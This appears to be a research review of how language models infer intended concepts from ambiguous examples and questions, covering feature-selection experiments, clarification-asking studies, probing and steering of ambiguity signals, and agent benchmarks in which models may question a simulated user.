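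The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs and appeared to beat it over the first eight sentences. Control models fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve. A control prompt might mention both humans and animals but only indoor places. A model can solve such a prompt by finding whatever varies, so it gets no practice comparing two candidate features.

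Fine-tuning on sentences about animals and religious leaders can't have taught davinci what a negation is, so the model must already have had usable information about the held-out features. Fine-tuning improved how it chose between them. This is good evidence that davinci's original errors came from selecting the wrong concept, though it does not show whether the model did not use the intended feature or gave another feature more weight.

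### Which feature GPT-3 preferred

AmbiBench tests whether a model finds the intended concept when the examples show which one it is. Si and colleagues instead tested which feature a model uses when the examples fit two equally well. Each of their prompts contained 16 such examples. In one prompt, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, and those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants. The test items then separated the two features, for instance with positive restaurant reviews.

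One feature in each pair was the default, the one the dataset normally labels. The alternatives included topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. The table gives the share of answers that followed the default feature, averaged over the alternatives, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Default feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 89.3% | 97.3% |
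| Whether one sentence follows from another | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no answer to a question | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, the model followed the default features because they were familiar, and that familiarity would not help a user who wanted something unusual.

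In Bayesian terms, such a preference is a prior. For two candidate concepts A and B, a Bayesian learner's odds after N examples are

odds(A : B) = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N,

where each r is the probability of that example under A divided by its probability under B. An ambiguous example has r = 1, so adding more of them leaves the prior in charge.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use a similar framework to prove that examples can identify the intended task exponentially fast. The rate depends on which alternative task is hardest to distinguish from the intended one, and the proof assumes that the examples provide some evidence against every alternative. An experiment in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) fits this account. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters answered the same test questions after seeing either ambiguous examples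 or examples that identified the rule more clearly. Accuracy was higher with the clearer examples on both tasks tested, and the advantage generally grew with more examples.

### Changing the preference

Si and colleagues tried four ways to steer GPT-3 towards a chosen feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that hinted at the feature, added an instruction that named it, followed each example with a short explanation, or replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones. The table shows how often the models followed the alternative feature when it was the target.

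| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction did not help davinci, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For text-davinci-002, eight disambiguating examples helped slightly less on average than a sentence describing the feature.

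These averages combine very different cases. When the examples fit both topic and sentiment, text-davinci-002 classified reviews by topic only 7.6% of the time. Disambiguating examples raised this to 99.3%. When the target was whether a review ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop, disambiguating examples raised the share classified that way only from 0.9% to 2.0%.

A strong prior does not plausibly explain the punctuation result. Suppose a Bayesian learner expects 5% of labels to be wrong. Each disambiguating example then multiplies the odds in favor of punctuation by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and eight multiply them by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. Perhaps text-davinci-002 hardly treated punctuation as a possible basis for the labels, or could not detect it reliably. Explanations that pointed out the punctuation in every example raised the share to 49.5%, which could reflect partial success or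 guessing. A control task like those in MSGS would show whether the model could detect punctuation at all.

### Newer models and conflicting evidence

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examined how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, infers a task from examples. In one task, the model had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Verbs like "cut", which have the same form in both tenses, are ambiguous examples because they also fit the simpler task of copying the word. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the model still answered correctly 95% of the time. The ambiguous examples changed how the model represented the unambiguous ones, and those representations then carried information about the task to the final answer. This let the model infer the past-tense task even though most of the examples also fit copying.

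A single example can also have too much influence. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed a different operation. Across this task and another that used made-up words, one contradictory example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. When the contradictory example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer used that example's operation 81% of the time.

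Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but clear predictions emerged only in late layers. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, improved performance by more than 10%. The models had therefore encoded the correct operation, but the rival operation sometimes outweighed it. It is less surprising that the probes detected the rival operation, since one example in the prompt contains it.

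The examples in a prompt can also contradict what a model already knows. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 such prompts in subjects from physics to history. The examples consistently apply a false rule, but the final question calls for the real answer. The paper's *Reality Rate* is the share of real answers among responses that match either the real answer or the false rule.

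| Model | Real answer | Answer from the false rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 13.56% |

These figures do not mean that the models are worse than GPT-3 at choosing between ambiguous concepts, because here all the examples support one rule and the difficulty is deciding whether to apply it to the question. The only clues are phrases that present the rule as, for example, a personal theory, and there is no instruction to ignore it. A user who gives several consistent examples often does want the model to continue the pattern, so whether some of the answers count as errors depends on how one reads the prompt.

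Ignorance of the real answers is not the main cause, at least in the Qwen3 base models that Li and colleagues studied more closely. Removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by 29.83 points on average, and removing the statement of the rule as well raised it by 43.82 points. As model size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on ordinary in-context learning rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, but the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%.

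Training on prompts that require a choice helped here, as it had on AmbiBench. Li and colleagues trained four models on prompts, some with examples that applied to the question and some with examples that did not. This improved both ordinary in-context learning and resistance to false rules. Earlier methods that train models only to follow their examples could weaken that resistance.

A familiar task can also interfere with following an explicit instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested small models with instructions that conflicted with a task's usual aim. It reports that models failed to follow these instructions in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and mathematics, and its design separates these failures from failures to do the ordinary task.

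### Beyond two known candidates

AmbiBench's features are few, easy and known in advance. Success shows that a model can choose between two such features, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar intention. Late in a series, a model may sometimes answer correctly without the general concept, by reusing the label that went with the same noun earlier. The human and animal subjects come from a list of 20 nouns, so the chance that the noun in the twentieth sentence has already appeared is 1 − (19/20)¹⁹, or 62%.

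More candidates also require more evidence. If k candidate features vary independently and divide the sentences evenly, the average number of wrong candidates that still fit after m labelled examples is

(k − 1) / 2^(m−1).

With two candidates and five examples, this average is 0.06. With 1,000 candidates and five examples it is 62, and it takes 11 examples to bring it down to about one. Correlated candidates require even more examples.

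The *number game* has a wider range of candidate concepts. A participant sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 and judges which others belong to the same concept. The candidates include rules, such as even numbers, and intervals, such as 20 to 30. A Bayesian model of the game favours smaller concepts, since each example is more probable if it comes from a smaller set. The numbers 2 and 8 have probability (1/50)² under "even numbers" and (1/6)² under "powers of two from 2 to 64", so they are about 69 times as probable under the powers of two.

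In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 255 sets of numbers. People generalised from one example, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With more examples it found rules, but it used intervals much less than people did. Its answers were closest to those of a learner that ignores priors and picks the concept under which the examples are most probable. Given only the number 10, that concept is the interval containing just 10. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a model can recognise rules well and still generalise differently from the person who chose the examples.

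Real requests may also lack information that a model can't recover by choosing between two features. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, includes a test that shortens prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. *Ambig-DS* (2026) pairs fully specified data-science tasks with versions that leave open what to predict or how to measure success. Comparing a model's results on the two versions can show whether it has trouble with the work itself or with inferring what the user wants.

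Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, in which text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create cloud storage for people named in the requests. Both examples in the prompt used Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes chose a different region, and it did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name from one of these other origins led the model to handle other names of that origin almost perfectly. But a developer would need to suspect that names mattered to think of adding such an example.

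## Answering ambiguous questions without asking

When a prompt fits several concepts, a chat model can ask which one the user means. With ordinary factual questions, it rarely does. It answers under a *default reading*, the interpretation it adopts when it doesn't ask, and usually doesn't mention the others. Some researchers conclude that models recognise the ambiguity but don't act on it. They have shown clearly that models seldom ask, but the evidence that they recognise the ambiguity is much weaker.

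### Questions that look complete

Most of this research uses a dataset from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). It covers 14,042 questions from an existing benchmark, more than half of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, annotators listed the plausible answers and wrote a more specific version of the question to match each answer. For example, one version of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" names the NBA.

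The ambiguity can be hard to spot. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) separate visibly defective questions, such as those that have broken grammar or refer to nothing in particular, from well-formed questions that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, but the wording doesn't show this. They classified 414 of 1,679 AmbigQA questions as ambiguous, all of them well formed.

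Some of AmbigQA's labels are also doubtful, so a model that disagrees with them is sometimes right. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. AmbigQA counts "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because annotators gave a peak, a state and a country, but these all describe the same place. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, 206 questions that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous are clear. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, reject other labels, such as the one for "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", because the more specific versions of that question ask about particular past years.

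### Judging ambiguity and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they responded to each question, and a separate model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question, with or without an answer. The table shows the results for models given no retrieved passages. Each balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

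| Model | Ambiguous questions judged correctly | Clear questions judged correctly | Balanced accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
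| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Nine of the ten models correctly labelled 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

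The models' balanced accuracies in telling ambiguous questions from clear ones ranged from 51% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. These are too low to support the word "knowing" in Su and Cardie's description of the pattern as "knowing but not showing". Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones. GPT-4o recognised more of the ambiguous questions than the other models did, partly because it called most questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 52.2% of their more specific versions.

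Labelling errors lower these scores but probably don't explain the whole shortfall. If a third of the questions labelled ambiguous were actually clear, a perfect judge would agree with two thirds of the "ambiguous" labels and all of the "clear" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%.

A model can correctly judge that a question is ambiguous but identify a different ambiguity from the one people noticed. Su and Cardie used another model to classify the explanations behind correct judgements. By that classification, most of the ten models too often cited people or things that share a name, and too rarely cited scope. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because it could be asking for a continent, a front or a single battle.

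The models still failed to act on their own judgements, accurate or not. GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two. Asking wasn't always a response to ambiguity either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, seeking clarification on 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one.

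The difference in instructions may explain part of the gap. The judging prompt listed several ways a question can be ambiguous and requested the possible interpretations, while the other test called for an answer. But Su and Cardie also report that GPT-4.1 scored 52.0% on ambiguous questions under a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous", compared with 53.2% normally. If it had refused every question it judged ambiguous, it could not have scored above 24.5%. Assuming the setting did what its name suggests, permission to refuse made little difference.

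Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them less likely to call a question ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages acted mainly as a sign that the question was answerable. This can't be the whole effect, because balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, and the average rose from 56% to 60%. The passages also made Haiku more selective about asking. Its rate of asking fell to 2.4% for ambiguous questions and 0.5% for clear ones.

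### Reading ambiguity from activations

A model that is poor at judging ambiguity when asked might still represent it internally. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on an unstated time or place. The clear questions were more specific versions of the ambiguous ones.

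The researchers ran each question through a model, averaged the activations over all its tokens at layer 14, and trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes were about 91% to 97% accurate. The same models did far worse when prompted to identify ambiguous questions. Their accuracy ranged from 47% to 60% across three prompting methods, while guessing would give 50%.

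The signal was also concentrated in very few components of the activations. The researchers ranked the components by their weight in the probe, then added random noise to the top few to see how far accuracy fell. This identified one component in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, which they call *ambiguity-encoding neurons*. Probes using only these components still scored 89% to 97%.

As with the robot recordings in *FactoryBench*, the probe may be detecting something simpler, such as length or extra detail, rather than whether a question has several answers. The clear questions are usually longer than the ambiguous ones because their writers made them clear by adding a name, date or place.

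Averaging over tokens could make length especially easy to read. In many language models, a few components take very large values at the first token of a text and much smaller ones elsewhere. Suppose such a component has the value M at the first of T tokens and values near zero at the rest. Its average is then about

M / T,

which depends only on the length of the question. If each word counts as one token, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" gives M/8. The version that asks about "the NBA All-Star game in 2018" gives M/10, which is 20% lower.

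This would explain why one component can be enough and why each model's neurons were the same for both datasets. It would also fit the finding that accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer, earlier than one might expect if the model first had to retrieve which things share a name. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared their probes with prompting methods and a measure of the model's uncertainty, but not with a classifier that uses only length.

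They did check for false alarms on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, most of which are clear. Classifiers based on the selected neurons labeled between 88.7% and 98.5% of them as clear. But trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so a classifier that only detected length might also pass this check. A stricter test would compare questions like "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "What is the capital of Armenia?", which have the same length and form but differ in ambiguity.

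### Steering a model towards abstention

Zhang and colleagues also steered the models to test whether the neurons affect behaviour. They used GPT-4.1 to sort each model's responses to ambiguous questions into direct answers and abstentions, which include both clarifying questions and refusals. They then took 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear ones, and found the direction along which their activations varied most. They added this direction to the activations on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had previously answered directly. The table shows how many of those answers became abstentions.

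| Model | Neurons selected | AmbigQA, selected neurons | AmbigQA, whole vector | SituatedQA, selected neurons | SituatedQA, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% | 68.8% | 23.8% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

Steering the selected neurons in the opposite direction turned 17% to 56% of abstentions into direct answers.

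These are large effects for so few neurons, but they don't show that the models use a representation of ambiguity. The researchers built the direction from questions on which the model had already abstained, so it may include whatever made the model abstain. Adding such a direction would produce more abstentions whether or not the model represents ambiguity. The direction may also reflect question length, since the clear questions were again the more specific versions. The researchers compared the selected neurons with larger sets, but not with random neurons pushed equally hard.

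Many abstentions may also be of little use to the person asking. For example, Gemma named a prime minister of Iraq before steering, but afterwards replied that it had no access to real-time information. The judging instructions explicitly counted such replies as acceptable abstentions, although they neither answer the question nor ask what the user meant.

In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often three models that answer questions about images asked clarifying questions. A question such as "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. They built a steering direction from the difference between responses that addressed the ambiguity and responses that chose one interpretation. At the steered layers, this direction separated the two kinds of response with at least 99.2% accuracy, but steering alone never raised the rate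 of clarifying questions to 20%.

An instruction to ask when the intended person or object was unclear worked better than steering alone. Qwen3-VL asked clarifying questions for 3% of ambiguous inputs with steering alone, 44% with the instruction alone, and 92% with both. The model could therefore ask, though it almost never did by default.

The combination also made the models respond to clear inputs as if they were ambiguous. Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict whether each input was ambiguous, and used its prediction to steer the models towards or away from an ambiguity-aware response. This raised the average share of inputs that the models handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%.

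### When the wording reveals the gap

Models ask more often when the missing information is obvious. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) removed the main person or thing named in each of 142 factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models sought clarification or refused to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions, with little variation between models. They almost always answered the original questions.

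This rate is far above those in Su and Cardie's study, probably because the questions differ. "This chief" refers to nobody in the conversation, so even a model with no information about Geronimo could detect the problem. The AmbigQA questions that Lee and colleagues classified had no such visible defects. To detect the ambiguity in those, a model needs information about another possible answer, and it may arrive at a familiar answer before any other.

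Other differences make the comparison imprecise. The 33.7% includes refusals, and some shortened questions were still specific enough that the models arguably didn't need to ask. The models also differed and were mostly newer, though in the one family that allows a comparison between generations, Gemma 3 27B asked on 33.1% of the questions and the newer Gemma 4 31B on 32.4%.

The 33.7% rate also depends on relabelling. The scoring rules had a separate category for requests for clarification, but the two human raters had marked these requests as wrong answers or, occasionally, as correct ones. An AI-assisted review changed 238 labels on the shortened questions to follow the original rules, and these account for all but one of the 239 cases behind the rate. The researchers published every change.

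When the models did answer the shortened questions, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the full questions. Readers would have had little warning from the wording. Of the wrong answers to shortened questions, 27.3% contained a hedge such as "I think", compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to full questions, a difference too small to rule out chance.

### Readings that the model does not know

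A model may also fail to ask because it knows only one answer. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film can't choose between them, however well it handles ambiguity. They therefore distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of valid answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a particular model can give.

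Researchers have proposed that a model should abstain if it can give none of the valid answers, answer if it can give one, and ask for clarification if it can give two or more. They asked models each specific version of a question ten times, and counted a model as able to give an answer if it was right at least nine times. Larger models could generally give more of the valid answers, but even GPT-5.5, the strongest tested, fell well short of giving them all.

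Su and Cardie's figures suggest that missing knowledge could explain only part of the failure to ask. They also tested their models on all the specific versions of each ambiguous question. GPT-4.1 answered every version correctly for 21.4% of the ambiguous questions, or about 123 of the 575, but it asked about only two. It therefore didn't ask about many questions that it could have answered on any reading. Some versions have the same answer, so the number of these questions with a real choice between answers is somewhat lower, but probably still well above two.

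Missing knowledge better explains the results of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered every version correctly for only 3.3% of the ambiguous questions. It often lacks the relevant alternative, whereas GPT-4.1 often has it but does not act on it.

A model may not consider all the answers it knows when it receives an ambiguous question. Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, makes the model consider them by having it list possible answers several times and write a specific question to match each one. It then asks the model those questions and keeps only the answers that the model usually gives again. The number of answers left determines whether the model should abstain, answer or ask. This generally led to better choices than asking the model directly what to do, while explaining the rule in the prompt gave little consistent improvement.

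The rule makes less sense for the user. A model may know that there are two *Jungle Book* films without knowing who voiced the snake in one of them. It can give only one valid answer, so under the rule it should answer without asking, even though the user may have meant the other film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations that a model recognises but can't answer. CircleClar also accepts a wrong answer if the model gives it consistently.

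### Rewards for answering and the cost of asking

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that a model that knows several answers gives only one because of how developers collect human preferences. Annotators usually compare single responses. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and its benefit appears only after the user has replied. Training on such comparisons would favour direct answers, even those that assume too much. Su and Cardie likewise attribute their results to training that rewards responses people rate as helpful.

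Zhang, Knox and Choi present this as speculation, but they tested a different way of labelling preferences. For each AmbigQA question, they simulated several users who each had a different answer in mind. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then answered. They labelled as preferred the response that gave the most users the answer they expected, and chose the direct answer if there was a tie. When two users mean different things by a question, a good clarifying question can get both of them the answer they expected, while a direct answer can satisfy only one.

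This improved the match between the models' answers and the answers users expected by 4% to 5% over standard preference labels, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In another experiment, it improved decisions about when to ask by 3%. The gains show that the training signal affects asking, but not that ordinary preference labels caused existing chat models to answer without asking. Measuring how often one model asks before and after ordinary preference training would test that more directly. Models might also answer too readily because questions in their pretraining text are usually followed by answers.

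Benchmarks can also encourage models to guess instead of asking. Sadi and colleagues cite the argument that if an evaluation counts only correct answers, guessing always scores at least as well as asking. Their results fit this argument, but they tested only the models' behaviour, not its cause.

A model that asked about every possible ambiguity would be tiresome to use. Let p be the probability that the user means the default reading, and let a be the model's *full-information ceiling*, its accuracy once it is told which interpretation is meant. If a is the same for every reading, a direct answer satisfies the user with probability pa, while asking first raises this to a. Let c be the cost of a question to the user, as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. Asking is worthwhile when

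(1 − p)a > c.

GPT-4.1 answered 55% of the specific versions correctly, so take a = 0.55, and let c = 0.1. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two readings, the left side is 0.275, so the model should ask. If nine users in ten mean the default reading, the left side is 0.055, so the model should answer. A question can be ambiguous even when almost everyone means the same thing by it, so some of the direct answers in these studies may have been reasonable.

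A model that judges ambiguity poorly will ask more needless questions if it acts on its judgement. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous in Su and Cardie's test, it would have asked about 654 of the 1,000 questions. According to the labels, 220 of these, or 34%, were clear. Asking about all 1,000 would have raised that share only to 42.5%. So besides being trained to act on its judgement, this model would have needed to judge ambiguity better.

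People also often guess rather than ask. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. When a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing, the builders hardly ever asked which was meant. They acted on a guess and let their partner correct them. They did ask about missing details, such as the colour of a block. Language models in the same situations asked more about ambiguous phrases, but their prompt told them to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear.

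Wrong guesses in Minecraft often did little harm because the partner could see and correct them at once, though one ambiguous instruction led to extensive rebuilding. But a person who asks a factual question may never learn that the model chose a different reading, and an agent may take many more steps based on a wrong guess. A model can reduce this risk without asking by stating the reading it has assumed, for instance by starting its answer with "In the 1967 film". Sadi and colleagues found that the models stated such an assumption, or noted that context was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to shortened questions.

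## Agents that can ask the user but settle on one reading

Several benchmarks let web-search and coding agents ask the user what a request means. Most agents still end up with the wrong reading. Some hardly ask, while others ask but fail to use the replies.

In the benchmarks where agents can ask, the researchers put the user's intention in a note that only a simulated user can see. A probe therefore couldn't find the intended reading in the model before the model asks. At most, the model can represent that the request has several readings, and it may do so and still act on just one.

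### A sport that resembles baseball

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) contains 210 questions that an agent can't settle by searching. Each gives only features that an obscure target shares with a popular distractor. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile while the other side spreads out to intercept it in the air. Baseball fits, but the intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport. The features that separate the two, such as a plastic puck and wooden boards for blocking it, are in a note hidden from the agent.

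At each step, the agent can search the web, ask a yes-or-no question or give its final answer. GPT-4o plays the user and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the note. The agent is instructed to identify missing information before answering, which encourages it to ask questions.

The best of 17 models, GPT-5, scored 13.73%. When models had full information because they received the note at the start, the highest score was 71.5%, by OpenAI's o3. The table shows accuracy for four of the models under different conditions.

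| Model | Memory only | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Given the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

All four did better with questions alone than with questions and search. Searching may take up steps the agent would otherwise use to ask questions, and a search based on shared features will tend to return the popular distractor.

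GPT-5 also asked few questions when it was allowed more steps. On a sample of 50 questions, raising the limit from five steps to 20 increased the average number it asked from 1.14 to 1.90, and its accuracy from 14% to 20%. When Deng and colleagues required it to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy reached 40%. GPT-5 could therefore find and use much more information than it asked for when no minimum was set.

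Other models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 4% and 8% when free to choose whether to ask, and between 10% and 18% when forced to ask. GPT-4o-mini did not improve. In the main test it had asked in 74% of its steps, far more than any other model, but scored only 7%.

In one failed run, the agent asked sensible questions but still gave the wrong answer. It learned that the projectile in the Hornussen question was a puck, not a ball, and that players hit it with sticks. When it asked whether they played on ice, the simulated user replied "I don't know" because the note didn't mention the surface. The agent then searched for puck sports, found only pages about hockey, and answered "ice hockey". The replies had ruled out baseball, but the agent settled on another popular sport, even though ice hockey players don't take turns hitting the puck.

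The yes-or-no format limits how much an agent can learn from each question, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. When the simulated user could reply in ordinary sentences, GPT-5 scored 25.7%, still far below the 67.9% it reached with the note.

Deng and colleagues also compared models released over 15 months. Scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult but fully specified searches, rose from about 10% to 70%, while scores on InteractComp stayed between about 6% and 14%. The models evidently got better at searching without getting better at asking for clarification. But the flat InteractComp scores may partly result from how the test was built. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer without asking, which removed questions on which newer models might have gained through better searching or reasoning.

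### Meta's operating income

In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions an analyst might plausibly ask about a company's accounts. Each of the 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, has two defensible answers in the company's filings.

One question is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023, the whole company earned $46.75 billion, while its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook and Instagram, earned $62.87 billion. The segment's figure is higher because Meta's other segment, Reality Labs, lost about $16.12 billion. The hidden note specifies the company total, so the intended answer is $46.75 billion.

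As in InteractComp, the agent can search, ask yes-or-no questions and give an answer, in at most ten steps. The search returns a passage that contains both figures. The table shows accuracy on the full set.

| Model | Search only | Search and questions | At least four questions required | Told the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
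| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.3% | 11.6% | Not tested | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.8% | 28.9% | Not tested | 91.9% |

All five models could pick out the right figure once they knew which one the user wanted. When they had to find this out themselves, the best score was 28.9%. Of the 16 models tested, 11 did no better when they could search and ask the user questions than when they could only search.

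In a pilot on 50 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44%, the highest of any model that could ask, but this does not show a large advance over the models in the table. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% with search alone. The pilot questions also seem easier, since GPT-5 scored 34% on a 50-question subset and 20.2% on the full set. The newer GPT-5.6 scored 30% in the pilot. On 50 questions, a ten-point difference is only five answers.

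### Asking without using the reply

On InteractComp, GPT-5 mostly failed because it answered too soon, but on FinInteract it asked at least one question in 98.8% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that the most common outcome was a question about the right kind of ambiguity followed by a wrong answer. This happened in 67% of cases for GPT-5, 89% for GPT-4o and 90% for GPT-5-mini.

These figures rely on a generous definition, which counts a question as well aimed if it mentions the relevant kind of ambiguity at all, even alongside other things. By this measure, 86% of GPT-5's questions and 94% of GPT-4o's qualified. When Wang and colleagues counted only questions that were mainly about that kind of ambiguity, the shares fell to 6% and 4%. The models usually focused on confirming the reporting period.

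A yes-or-no reply to a compound question can be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent asks whether the user wants the company's total for 2022. If the user replies "no", the agent can't tell whether the year or the total was wrong. Some apparent misuses of a reply may therefore come from a question that could not have settled what the user meant.

The models also had trouble committing to an answer. In 87% of its errors, GPT-4o gave a response such as a request to specify the exact period after the simulated user had already replied. GPT-5-mini kept asking open-ended questions until it ran out of steps or ended on an unanswered question. It still got none of 50 cases right when Wang and colleagues tried a simulated user that could answer such questions in full, so the yes-or-no format was not the main cause of its failure.

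### Why forced questions help in one test and hurt in another

Requiring GPT-5 to ask more questions raised its accuracy to 40% on InteractComp but lowered it from 20.2% to 1.5% on FinInteract. These results are compatible if the model's main problem differed between the tests. On InteractComp, GPT-5 asked only one or two questions when left to choose, and each further reply could rule out more candidates. On FinInteract, it already asked questions in almost every case. It needed one precise question and a firm answer, which a rule to ask more questions did not provide.

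Wang and colleagues suggest that the forced questions used up the agent's steps on unimportant details. Four questions alone would not exhaust a limit of ten steps, but they leave fewer steps for an agent that keeps asking. InteractComp's forced runs must have allowed more than ten steps, because GPT-5 averaged up to 11.56 questions in them.

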